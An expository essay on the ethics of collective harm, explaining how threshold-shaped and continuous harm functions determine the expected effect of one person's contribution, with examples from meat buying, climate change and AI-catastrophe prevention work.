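# Continuous and Threshold-Shaped Harm in Climate Change and AI Catastrophe: What One Person's Contribution Is Worth

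## How harm can depend on the total of many people's acts

Many small acts can combine to produce large harms or large benefits. In climate change, the standard example, billions of people burn fuel, and the accumulated gases cause warming that hurts people who may live far away or much later. Elections, overfishing and the meat trade have a similar structure. The effort to prevent an AI catastrophe, in which advanced artificial intelligence does enormous and perhaps irreversible damage, arguably does too, since many researchers, donors and officials each contribute a small part. Each case raises the question of what one person's contribution is worth.

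One person's contribution to a collective harm often seems to make no difference. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* gives everyday examples: the climate problem looks just as bad with one fewer driver on the road, and the same candidate wins a national election with one fewer vote. Nefsky also retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's Drops of Water case, in which ten thousand men lie in a desert with a painful thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart whose contents will be shared evenly among the men. All the pints together would relieve the thirst, but any one pint gives each man only about one extra drop. Each owner of a pint can reason that nobody will feel a drop more or less, and so keep the water, but if they all do this, the men get none.

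Some arguments that one person's contribution doesn't matter are mistaken. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, points out that "the problem will still exist whatever I do" does not imply "what I do makes no difference", because most problems come in degrees. A small share of a huge problem can also be important in itself. Paying for one child's schooling barely reduces global poverty, but it may change that child's life. Other cases are harder, and judging them requires knowing how the harm depends on the total of everyone's acts.

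### Three shapes of harm

The *harm function* relates the total of everyone's contributions to the harm that results. Suppose 100 people can each make one contribution, and the harm is zero if nobody contributes and 1,000 days of illness if everyone does. The average effect of a contribution is the total effect divided by the number of contributions, or 10 days in this case. These figures don't determine how the harm rises from 0 to 1,000 days as the number of contributions grows.

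*Continuous harm* changes a little with every contribution that somebody adds or removes. In the simplest version, each contribution adds 10 days of harm, so 100 contributions cause 1,000 days. Contributions can also add different amounts. If the harm in days is one-tenth of the square of the number of contributions, 100 contributions still cause 1,000 days, but the 11th adds about 2 days and the 91st about 18.

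*Stepwise harm* jumps at many levels of total contributions, called thresholds. Suppose illness rises by 100 days at the 10th contribution, again at the 20th, and so on up to the 100th. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who works roughly like this, ordering another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25.

*Single-threshold harm* is absent below a single threshold and complete once contributions reach it. If the threshold in the numerical example is 60, fifty-nine contributions do no harm, sixty do the full 1,000 days' worth, and the remaining forty add nothing. If all 100 people contribute, no single person could have prevented the illness by staying out, although any 41 of them together could have. Kagan's fishing village comes close to this kind of harm. The villagers can take a few extra fish without affecting the stock's ability to replenish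 itself, but if they take one too many, the population crashes.

The hundred successive changes have to add up to 1,000 days, so they cannot all be zero. Nefsky resists applying this argument to cases like Drops of Water. As Venkatesh reports the view, any thresholds in a man's thirst are too vague for one more drop ever to cross them. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies to the parallel case of slowly rising pain. Two neighbouring levels of pain may differ even if the patient cannot tell them apart, and a chain of exactly equal levels could never lead from no pain to agony. This reply seems right where the harm has a definite size, as deaths and days of illness do.

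A harm can be both gradual and threshold-shaped. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) models climate treaties with both gradual damage, which falls steadily as countries cut emissions, and a catastrophic loss, which occurs only if their combined cuts fall short of a threshold. Harm may also rise unevenly. In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) considers the possibility that weather is so chaotic that one person's emissions sometimes cause a storm and sometimes prevent one. The graph of harm against emissions would then jump down as well as up, while still rising overall.

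### When one contribution is decisive

A *decisive contribution* is one without which the total would not have reached the threshold. Kagan shows that whether a contribution is decisive depends on the final total, not on who happens to act when the threshold is crossed. Suppose customers buy 67 chickens in a day and the butcher orders a crate for every 25 sold. The 50th customer triggers the second order, but if that customer had bought nothing, the next one would have triggered it instead. The butcher would still have ordered two crates, so no single purchase made a difference. If the day's sales had come to exactly 50, all 50 purchases would have been decisive, including the first.

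So what counts is where the total ends up. Call the distance between the total that others will finally contribute and the threshold the *gap*. With a threshold of 60 and 59 other contributors, the gap is one and a further contribution is decisive. With 40 others the gap is twenty, and one more contribution does nothing. With 75 others the threshold is already fifteen behind, and again one more does nothing. (Kagan notes an exception. If each act carries its own fixed chance of setting off the disaster, whatever other people do, then the size of the group is irrelevant and the gap has no role.)

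People rarely know the gap, but they have *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The usual way to act on credences is by expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Venkatesh illustrates this with a gun that has only some of its chambers loaded. With one bullet in six chambers, pulling the trigger most likely hurts nobody, but the expected harm is a sixth of a death, which is enough to condemn the act. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, reasons the same way about greenhouse gases, arguing that one person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm.

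### The expected effect of one contribution

For a single threshold the calculation is short. Let L be the loss from crossing it, Q the total without the contribution in question, and F(Q) the credence that the threshold lies at or below Q. The expected loss is L × F(Q). A further contribution of size d raises it to L × F(Q + d), so the contribution adds

L × [F(Q + d) − F(Q)].

The bracket is the credence that the threshold lies in the thin slice between Q and Q + d, which is the credence that the contribution is decisive. If d is small, the slice has a width of d and a nearly constant height f, where f is the *threshold density*: the probability, per unit of contribution, that the threshold lies exactly where the total ends up. The *expected marginal effect*, the probability-weighted difference that one more contribution makes, is therefore about

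**L × f × d.**

If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, then f is 1/100, and with a loss of 1,000 days one contribution adds 10 expected days of illness. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 70, f is 1/20 inside that range and zero outside it, so one contribution adds 50 expected days if it falls inside the range and none otherwise.

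For continuous harm, the slope of the harm function replaces L × f. On the straight line above, the slope is 10 days per contribution, the same figure as in the case with a threshold anywhere from 1 to 100. If a harm has both a continuous part and a threshold part, the two terms add. In Barrett's model, one more unit of emission cuts brings each country a steady gain from slower gradual change plus X × f, where X is the catastrophic loss. These contributions lower the expected loss instead of raising it, but the formula is otherwise the same. It also applies to a safety contribution, which is one person's work, money or advocacy meant to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

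The loss L may be uncertain, but Barrett shows that someone neutral about risk can use its expected value instead. The quantity d is the change in the final total, which may be much smaller than the act. Venkatesh uses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research and knows that another scientist will take it if he doesn't. George's work may be substantial, but if the replacement would do equivalent work, d is zero, and so is the product, whatever the value of f. When d is large, as it might be for a government, f can vary a good deal between Q and Q + d, so the full difference F(Q + d) − F(Q) has to replace the approximation f × d.

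The density f is the hardest of the three to estimate, partly because it depends on two unknowns, the threshold and what everybody else will do. Hedden points out in a note that total ignorance about each of them separately would not determine f, since the two may be correlated. For example, if a manufacturer always keeps capacity well above demand, demand is unlikely to reach the threshold whether it is high or low. Strictly, then, f is the probability density, at zero, of the gap between the threshold and the total of everybody else's acts.

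Barrett cites an estimate that the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. That makes f 1/200, so each extra part per million adds half a percentage point to the chance of crossing the threshold. Cullity, using figures from the 2010s, puts the yearly rise at 2 parts per million and attributes about one two-billionth of it to one person in a high-emitting country. That person's emissions for a year would then have about one chance in 200 billion of being decisive. Whether that chance is negligible depends on L, and the figure itself depends on the assumption that every value in the range is equally likely.

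### How uncertainty smooths a step

When everybody knows that the threshold is 60, a contribution is worth 1,000 days of illness if exactly 59 other people contribute and zero otherwise. If people have to choose without knowing the threshold, the sudden jump in damage becomes a continuous curve of expected damage, a point Barrett makes about treaties. The catastrophe itself will still happen completely or not at all, and nobody will ever observe the "expected" 10 or 50 days.

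The slope can vary greatly. Suppose a person's credence about the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 60 contributions with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of it lies between 50 and 70. The loss is again 1,000 days.

| Final total | Chance that the total has crossed the threshold | Threshold density, per contribution | Expected marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.4 days |
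| 50 | 16% | 2.4% | 24 days |
| 60 | 50% | 4.0% | 40 days |
| 70 | 84% | 2.4% | 24 days |
| 90 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.4 days |

The expected effect of one more contribution is about ninety times as large at 60 as at 30 or 90. The marginal effects still add up to about 1,000 days over the whole range. Uncertainty spreads the effect that was concentrated at one point over the neighbouring points, and the share at each point depends on the curve.

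The table also shows that the chance of the catastrophe happening is different from the chance that one person changes whether it happens, though people easily confuse the two. The catastrophe is nearly certain at a total of 90 and nearly impossible at 30, but one contribution is equally unlikely to change the outcome at either total.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, applies this distinction to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. A Pascal's mugging is a demand for a sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Defenders of AI safety work sometimes answer the charge by saying that the probability of catastrophe ("p(doom)") is not tiny. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and that a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet. The chance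 of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the toss. Thornley does think that an ordinary person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to escape the charge, because most people are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is a reason to think d is above zero, but it provides no estimate of f. A reader commented under the post that well-meant work may also make a catastrophe more likely, in which case d would be negative.

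The remaining question is how high f is where the total will actually end up, which depends on a person's evidence as well as on the world. Someone who knew both the threshold and how everyone else would act would nearly always find that one more contribution changes nothing, so Hedden expects the chance of being decisive to shrink in most cases as evidence accumulates. Someone whose evidence supports no single probability distribution has no single value of f to put into the formula. Kagan considers the ordinary case between these extremes, in which people know that a threshold exists but have no special information about how far they are from it. He concludes that f is then high enough to make the expected effect of one act about equal to the average effect.

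## The case that thresholds leave the expected effect of one act unchanged

The argument developed in a dispute about eating chicken. Peter Singer had claimed that each new vegetarian lowers the number of animals that farmers breed, and critics objected that the industry is far too big to react to one lost customer. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) accepted the objection but denied that it excuses anyone. He reasoned that the industry must react to some number of lost customers, so the market must have a series of thresholds. Perhaps there is one fewer large chicken unit for every 10,000 vegetarians. Each of them then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds, and a utilitarian, who judges acts by their likely effect on everyone's welfare, ranks that equally with the certainty of saving ten. Singer applied this reasoning only to people who have no idea whether their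 own decision is the one that takes demand below a threshold.

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, gives the same argument with 25 chickens per person a year, so that a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds is worth as much as sparing 25 for certain. He answers the objection that such a chance is too small to bother with by pointing out that a given plane is far less likely to need its oxygen masks in a given week, yet people would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew without working ones. He allows one exception, the case where it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken, because one person's chance would then be zero.

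Norcross also has an argument that doesn't depend on chance. If vegetarianism is spreading, one more convert makes the industry reach its next threshold sooner. Suppose 20,000 people convert each year. An extra convert brings each crossing forward by a 20,000th of a year, about 26 minutes, which spares 12.5 birds. With two crossings a year, that comes to 25 birds, which exactly equals the average effect, but only because there is always another threshold to come.

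### Kagan's two kinds of case

Kagan put the argument in its most general form. He was defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results, against the charge that it can't condemn acts that together cause harm but individually make no difference. Kagan sees two ways such a situation could arise.

In a *triggering case*, most acts change nothing and some act changes a great deal. In an *imperceptible-difference case*, every act changes some underlying quantity too little for anyone to feel. Kagan's example of the second kind, adapted from Parfit, is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds a little current and apparently no pain, but all thousand together cause agony.

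Suppose n people act in a triggering case with a single trigger. One of the acts sets off a harm of size B, and nobody knows which. Each person has a 1/n chance of having performed that act, so the expected harm of each act is B/n. If the acts also do some good, g in total and in equal parts, each does g/n. Whenever B is larger than g, B/n is larger than g/n, so an act that does more harm than good when everybody performs it also does more expected harm than good when one person does. With several triggers, each sets off only part of B, but the chance of hitting one is correspondingly greater, so the expected harm of each act is still B/n.

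This step from the group to the individual is older than the chicken dispute. In 1971, Allan Gibbard wrote that a utilitarian tempted to cheat on gas use will estimate the likely effect of a large number of cheats and divide by that number. Budolfson (2018) quotes this version in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* but rejects the step, because people often know enough to put their chance of making a difference much lower.

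Critics have also attacked the comparison of harm with benefit. Nefsky imagines a thousand people torturing one victim. Each adds a fraction of a barely perceptible pain and gets a pleasant back massage for doing so. Expected value reasoning seems to permit each of them to take part. Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, replies that this is so only if the torturers gain more in total than the victim suffers. Whether many small pleasures can justify one person's agony is an old problem with adding up welfare, and it would remain even if every torturer's effect were obvious.

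### The butcher's crates

Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. A customer who knew that 24 had been sold since the last order could be sure that buying one would trigger an order for 25 more. Real customers don't know the count, so a customer knows only that there is a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, which makes the expected effect of the purchase one chicken.

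A purchase is decisive only if the day's sales end on an exact multiple of 25, as the example of the 67 chickens showed, so this first version is not quite right to treat the 25th buyer as the one who matters. Kagan shows that correcting this does not change the expected effect. A customer with no special information has no reason to think an exact multiple more or less likely than a total with any given remainder from 1 to 24. The chance that the total is an exact multiple is therefore still 1 in 25, and the expected effect is still one chicken.

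The customer doesn't need to know the size of a crate to work out the expected effect of buying one chicken. If the butcher reorders after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order for T chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken whether T is 25, 50 or 144. Chappell (2011), in *Consequentialism and Individual Impact*, condenses the argument to 1/N × N. The butcher's self-interest keeps the size of each order close to the number of sales that trigger it, because much smaller orders would leave the counter empty and much larger ones would leave chickens rotting.

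Kagan describes a customer for whom the argument fails. This customer has proof that the butcher orders more chickens only when sales reach a multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The 67th purchase then has an expected effect of zero, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists have no objection to it, apart from its influence on other people. He thinks customers rarely have such proof.

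The customer does not have to be very ignorant of how many chickens the others will buy for the chance of being decisive to be about 1/25. That chance is the sum of the customer's credences that the others will buy exactly 24, 49, 74 chickens and so on. If credence changes little over any stretch of 25 consecutive totals, each of those credences is about 1/25 of the probability in its own stretch. The stretches together contain all the probability, so the sum is about 1/25.

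The table shows how quickly this happens. It assumes that the customer's credence about the number of other buyers follows a bell curve centred somewhere in the hundreds. The two right-hand columns give the customer's lowest and highest chance of being decisive, depending on where the centre lies relative to the thresholds.

| Standard deviation of the credence | Thresholds every 25 purchases | One threshold only |
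|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0 to 20% | almost 0 to 20% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 8% | almost 0 to 8% |
| 12.5 | 3.9% to 4.1% | almost 0 to 3.2% |
| 25 | 4% | almost 0 to 1.6% |
| 100 | 4% | almost 0 to 0.4% |

With repeated thresholds, an uncertainty of half a crate is enough to bring the chance to about 4% wherever the curve is centred. More uncertainty also lowers the peak when there is only one threshold, but the chance always depends on where the curve is centred.

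Real markets are less tidy than the butcher's. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, deny that the chance must be 1/T, but they reach a similar result without assuming evenly spaced thresholds. They start from an economic estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens, fewer than a million because higher prices put off other buyers. A shopper doesn't know how many chickens Americans will eat in a year, and this ignorance smooths out whatever jumps there are in production. To measure it, Isaacs and colleagues define the *tightness* of a credence, which for a single-peaked curve is the probability inside a window of N purchases around the peak. If production never falls when purchases rise, and no N extra purchases add more than b × N chickens, then the expected effect of one purchase is at least

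(expected effect of N purchases) / N − b × tightness.

They take a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens with a standard deviation of 10 million, and a window of one million, which gives a tightness of 0.04. With b set at 2, one purchase adds at least 0.76 − 0.08 = 0.68 expected chickens. That is less than Kagan's one chicken but of the same order, which is enough for the case against buying a chicken if the bird suffers much more than the diner enjoys.

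### The single line in the lake

In Kagan's fishing village, by contrast, the stock collapses beyond a single unknown threshold. Suppose 40 villagers each take an extra fish and the stock crashes. One of those fish crossed the threshold, and each villager has a 1/40 chance of having caught it. The B/n calculation uses this chance, but by Kagan's own correction the relevant chance is that of making a difference, and a villager makes a difference only if the threshold lies exactly at the 40th fish. Kagan works out this correction for the butcher, where it doesn't affect his conclusion, but not for the fishing village.

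The chance that the threshold lies at the 40th fish is 1/40 if it is equally likely to lie at each fish from the first to the 40th. With other evidence, the chance can be almost anything. Villagers who are fairly sure that the lake can spare about 15 fish should expect the 40th to do almost no further damage. If a good survey has narrowed the threshold to between 38 and 42, with every value equally likely, the chance is 1 in 5, eight times Kagan's figure. If the villagers give the lake a 30% chance of surviving the loss of all 40 extra fish, and spread the remaining 70% evenly over the 40 fish, the chance is 0.7/40.

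The butcher's customer avoids this problem because another threshold is always close by. A customer who is wrong by 30 about the day's sales has moved away from one multiple of 25 and towards another. The lake has only one line, so nothing compensates for being far from it. The village loses its whole livelihood whether the lake could spare 15 fish or 150, so the size of the loss doesn't depend on where the line is, whereas the butcher orders larger crates less often. In the notation L × f × d, a purchase has L = T and f = 1/T, which cancel. For the lake, L is fixed and f is whatever value the evidence supports at the actual catch.

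Applied to the village, the inequality of Isaacs and colleagues requires b to be at least L/N, because a single stretch of N fish can now cause the whole loss L. The chance that N more fish would cross the line is never noticeably greater than the tightness, because no stretch of N possible totals can contain much more probability than that. The guaranteed minimum expected harm is therefore about zero. One more fish may still do great expected harm, but not knowing the total no longer guarantees it.

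The other argument from Isaacs and colleagues also fails for a single catastrophe. A million extra chicken purchases spread over the United States in a week would come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be odd if the millionth had a very different expected effect from the first. In an imaginary country with a million independent shops, every such purchase would have the same expected effect. But Isaacs and colleagues grant that this equality would not hold if the whole economy were one enormous shop with widely spaced thresholds, and a single catastrophe is like that shop with only one threshold.

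So the argument carries over from markets to a single catastrophe only if we also assume that credence about where the threshold lies is spread evenly over the whole range of possible totals. The expected marginal effects have the right average over that range whatever the credence, but a person contributes at one total, where the expected effect may differ from that average.

Hedden gives an extreme example in which one act has no chance of making a difference. Infinitely many people each have a switch. Everyone goes to hell if infinitely many people flip their switches, and to heaven if only finitely many do. One person's choice can't change whether that number is finite or infinite, so each person's expected effect is zero, even though their choices together determine the outcome.

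### Harms that may contain no trigger

All these calculations assume that some single act crosses a threshold. In a pure imperceptible-difference case no act would, so we could not multiply a small chance of crossing one by a large harm. Kagan therefore argues that such cases are impossible where the harm is felt. His reasoning is close to Hedden's about slowly rising pain, but he bases it on what the victim would report. The victim's answers to "Are you in pain?" must change somewhere between no switches and a thousand, though perhaps only from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to reporting it eleven times.

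Nefsky disputes this in a 2011 reply to Kagan. According to Hedden, Nefsky accuses Kagan of simply dismissing the sorites paradox, the puzzle in which adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, although adding enough grains does. Nefsky also questions the village example, because perhaps no particular fish triggers the crash, there being no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't. Another of Nefsky's examples is a machine that registers only whole kilovolts while somebody raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Near one kilovolt, the reading may change at any moment, most likely because of some disturbance in the room and not because of the last nanovolt.

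Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, replies that only the word "healthy" is vague. Each fish either breeds or doesn't, and has a definite number of offspring. Near the blurred boundary of "healthy", each fish or few fish removed makes the population's prospects slightly worse. Similarly, given the exact disturbance at that moment, there must be a lowest voltage at which the machine's reading would have changed. The nanovolt that mattered may have come before the last one, just as the decisive chicken need not be the last one sold. Hedden makes a similar reply about pain, arguing that even if no single switch turns "not painful" into "painful", some switch can change how painful the current is.

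These replies are persuasive for fish and voltages, but less so where what matters may itself be imprecise. A commenter on *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* asks whether it is unfair if two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water get shares that differ by one drop. If only rough equality matters, no single drop need make the division unfair. Chappell concedes that this case is more compelling, and suggests that each drop may make the division very slightly less fair, or that there is a sharp line nobody can know. Hedden accepts another exception, in which some outcomes may be on a par, neither better than the other nor exactly equal. A chain of such steps can lead from a good outcome to a bad one even though no single step makes things worse.

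Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, holds that an act can make real progress towards an outcome without changing which outcome occurs. That would give people a reason to contribute, but it would not provide a number to replace B/n.

Chappell's answer doesn't show that the expected effect of one act is B/n either. If the fish decline gradually, the harm to the village is continuous, and catching one more fish does damage equal to the slope of the harm function at the present catch. That slope can be steep over a short range and nearly flat everywhere else.

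## The objection that we often know the threshold is far away

If the harm function is flat over most of its range, someone who knows that the total lies on a flat stretch has no reason to expect one act to have the average effect. Budolfson thinks people are often in this position. The dispute is still about buying meat, but the objection applies to any contribution whose effect depends on a threshold. Singer, Norcross and Kagan had argued that one act's expected effect equals the average effect of all such acts, more or less regardless of how the market works. Budolfson replies that how the market works is crucial, because people who know something about it can often tell that the nearest threshold is far away.

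Budolfson imagines a man called Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. The shirts cost very little to make, so Richard prints far more than he needs and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. For many years he has printed 20,000 shirts at the start of each month and sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next; otherwise he will print 20,000 as usual. Unsold shirts fall apart after a month, so none carry over.

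A customer who knows all this is thinking of buying one shirt. The purchase makes a difference only if Richard sells exactly 18,000 other shirts that month, in which case he prints 5,000 more. The reasoning that worked for Kagan's butcher would give the customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, and so an expected effect of one shirt. Budolfson puts the expected effect at "essentially zero", because the chance of selling exactly that number is far below 1 in 5,000. Consequentialists often point out that when the chance of making a difference is smaller, the difference is larger. Budolfson replies that the larger difference offsets the smaller chance only if the two change in proportion. In Richard's case they don't, because the extra print run is 5,000 shirts however unlikely he is to need it.

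Budolfson finds two arguments behind the claim that the expected effect equals the average. In the first, a person knows that the number of people who will act falls within a large range of n, but not what the number is, and knows that n such acts would have a total effect of E. The conclusion is that one act has an expected effect of E/n. Budolfson calls this argument invalid. The premises are true of Richard's customer, who doesn't know this month's sales but knows that 5,000 extra sales would lead to 5,000 extra shirts, yet the expected effect of one purchase is nowhere near one shirt.

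The second argument adds the premise that the person has no further evidence about the effect of the act. Budolfson grants that the average might then be a reasonable estimate, but calls the argument unsound because the premise is generally false. People know something about how elections, shops and power grids work, and what they know usually supports a chance quite different from 1/n. Even complete ignorance would not settle the estimate, because assigning equal probability to every unit of the total gives a different answer from assigning it to every doubling (a log-uniform distribution).

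### How much depends on the tail

"Essentially zero" could mean many numbers. Suppose the customer's credence about the other sales follows a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95% of it in Richard's usual range. The threshold is then six standard deviations from the centre. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is about 1 in 80 billion, so one purchase adds about 0.00000006 expected shirts.

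Now suppose the customer has a 1% credence that something unusual will happen, such as a sudden craze for the shirts, and spreads it evenly over totals from 16,000 to 21,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then 1 in 500,000, and one purchase adds 0.01 expected shirts. Both this answer and the earlier one are far below one shirt, so Budolfson is right that the average is a bad estimate here. But this answer is more than 150,000 times the earlier one, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions about totals that Richard has never seen.

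If "many years" means ten, he has had 120 months without an exception. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, then puts the chance of an exception next month at 1 in 122. If half of that chance lies above the usual range, spread over the same 5,000 totals, one purchase adds about 0.004 shirts on average. This is much closer to the answer from the 1% tail than to the one from the bell curve. The bell curve's answer is also extremely sensitive to the curve's width. A standard deviation of 350 fits ten unbroken years better than one of 500, and it makes the expected effect about a hundred million times smaller. Probably nobody understands a T-shirt business well enough to justify such a figure.

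Isaacs and colleagues accept Budolfson's verdict on Richard, but they show how much a person has to know for an effect to become negligible. In an example from Andrew Chignell, a restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month and changes its order only if demand leaves a band between 995,000 and a million. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even if demand has stayed inside the band for ten years, buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches still raises the expected number of chickens ordered by more than 0.08. To bring this below 0.001, a customer would have to be over 99% sure that demand will be between 996,000 and 999,000, well inside the band. A reduction from 1 to 0.08 would change what the customer should do only if the harm to a chicken is less than about twelve times the benefit of eating it.

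### Why some acts are worth more than the average

Budolfson also claims that the chance of being decisive usually depends much more on the expected distance to the threshold than on the number of people involved. Richard's business illustrates this. Suppose everything about it doubles, so that the bell curve is centred on 30,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the threshold is 36,000 and the extra print run is 10,000 shirts. The chance of being decisive halves and the difference made by a decisive purchase doubles, so the expected effect of one purchase stays the same. If the business instead keeps its original size but the threshold is 17,000 rather than 18,000, the expected effect becomes about 22,000 times as large.

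One act can therefore be worth much more than the average, as well as much less, depending on how far away the threshold is. The table gives the expected number of extra shirts from one purchase when the threshold is 18,000, for bell curves with different centres and widths.

| Centre of the credence about other sales | Standard deviation 500 | Standard deviation 1,000 | Standard deviation 2,000 |
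|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 17,000 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 18,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If a customer's curve has a standard deviation of 500, a purchase adds more than one expected shirt whenever the curve is centred within about 830 sales of the threshold. That range covers a third of a band 5,000 sales wide around the threshold and accounts for about 90% of the total expected effect. If the standard deviation is 2,000, the customer should expect to add about a third of a shirt even when the curve is centred on 15,000.

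*Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) describes a choice in which this matters. A worker can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers, and three other people will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance. The night shift needs four, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join. Each shift has the same chance of success if the worker helps it. But on the day shift the worker's help makes no difference, because there will be enough organisers without it if the bill passes and too few with it if the bill fails. On the night shift the worker has a 50% chance of being decisive.

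Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. They also list Budolfson among the critics whom others have answered. But their day shift example has the same structure as Richard's business, and their principle implies the same conclusion about both. The principle is a good reason to look for places where help is likely to be decisive, but it does not guarantee that one contribution is generally worth the average.

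### What slack shows about distance

Richard's customer knows the threshold, the sales record and the printing rule. Ordinary buyers know much less, so Budolfson has to show that they can still tell that a threshold is far away. He appeals to buffers, the spare stock and waste that suppliers allow for at each stage between producer and buyer. He argues that the buffers' reliability matters, not their size. If people can be sure there will always be some slack, the chance that one purchase makes a difference quickly becomes "nearly infinitesimal".

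McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, agree that the expected effect depends on what people know about where thresholds lie, but deny that knowing slack exists tells a buyer this. They distinguish two kinds of slack. If a supplier restocks a warehouse only when it is almost empty, the distance between thresholds is one warehouse load, and a buyer who knows that the warehouse exists doesn't know how full it is. The other kind is waste that is always present because preventing it would cost too much, and the amount doesn't change when someone buys one more item. Leftover stock may even be a sign that a threshold is close, since it can mean that the supplier has been ordering too much and is about to cut back. McMullen and Halteman add that production thresholds move with prices and costs, which makes them even harder for a buyer to locate.

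Isaacs and colleagues make a similar point about two shops. One orders the amount it expects to sell, and the other orders that amount plus a thousand. The second shop wastes more, but a change in sales affects both orders equally. They agree with Budolfson that the signal from a single purchase will almost certainly get lost on its way to the producer, but deny that this makes its expected effect negligible. Suppose shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers send theirs by skywriting, and each method works 10% of the time. Each of a million purchases then has only 1% of the expected effect it would otherwise have. If a million purchases do have a large effect on production, the chance that any one signal gets through may be small but can't be nearly infinitesimal.

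This last argument works against random losses but not against a buffer that, like Richard's, absorbs small changes and passes on large ones. For that kind of buffer, the better reply is that buyers don't know how much of it is left. Budolfson's objection is therefore convincing when people have evidence about how far away the threshold is, and much weaker when they know only that there is a buffer. Richard's case also differs from many real ones because his shirts fall apart every month. If they lasted, and he printed another 5,000 whenever his stock ran low, sales of 15,000 a month would trigger about three print runs a month. A customer who didn't know his current stock would then be in the same position as the butcher's customer, with an expected effect of about one shirt.

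Chappell raises a different doubt in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*. We can be confident that a threshold is far away only if people's behaviour is stable or otherwise predictable, and social movements can disrupt that. Someone who is changing their own habits for moral reasons should be especially unsure how many others are about to do the same. This is a reason to give the credence a thicker tail. In the table, doubling the standard deviation from 500 to 1,000 raises the expected effect at 15,000 from almost nothing to 0.02 shirts. But this helps only if a movement could push the total towards the threshold, and a boycott of Richard's shirts would move his sales further from 18,000.

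### Whether individuals and groups get different verdicts

Budolfson argues that the objection is a problem for consequentialism by its own standards, because the theory implies that individuals should not bother to cooperate in cases where consequentialists themselves think they should. Chappell replies that there is often no such conflict. Let B be the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to cross the threshold, and C the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If B is larger than C, the willing people could not cross the threshold even by acting together, so it makes sense for them, individually and collectively, to do something else. Chappell argues that if C is at least as large as B, nobody has good grounds to be very confident that the threshold is out of reach.

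The first half of this reply is persuasive. It even fits the T-shirt case. Taken literally, Richard's rule has him print 20,000 shirts even if nobody buys any, so all his usual customers together are as powerless to reduce his output as any one of them. Budolfson imagines a version in which producers in a utilitarian society deliberately waste so much that no customer can affect production, which makes it acceptable to buy their products. That result is strange, but if no willing group could change production either, Chappell can blame the producers rather than a moral theory that correctly describes the customers' situation.

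The second half is less secure, because people can be willing to act and still know that the others won't. Suppose a project needs 3,000 contributors, and 5,000 people would contribute if they thought they ought to. Each is confident that no more than 200 others will do so. Each correctly concludes that one more contribution would be useless, and the project fails even though more than enough people were willing.

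Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, describe a two-person version. Jack and Jill can each either kill an animal for a meal or eat a vegan meal, and the harm is the same whether one or both of them kill. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is 10, a meat meal is worth 3 to the person who eats it, and a vegan meal is worth 2. The total is 4 if neither kills, −5 if only one does, and −4 if both do. If Jill is certain that Jack will kill, the total is higher if she kills too, and if she is certain that he won't, it is higher if she refrains. So if both kill, each has done the best thing given what the other does, but the total is −4 when it could have been 4.

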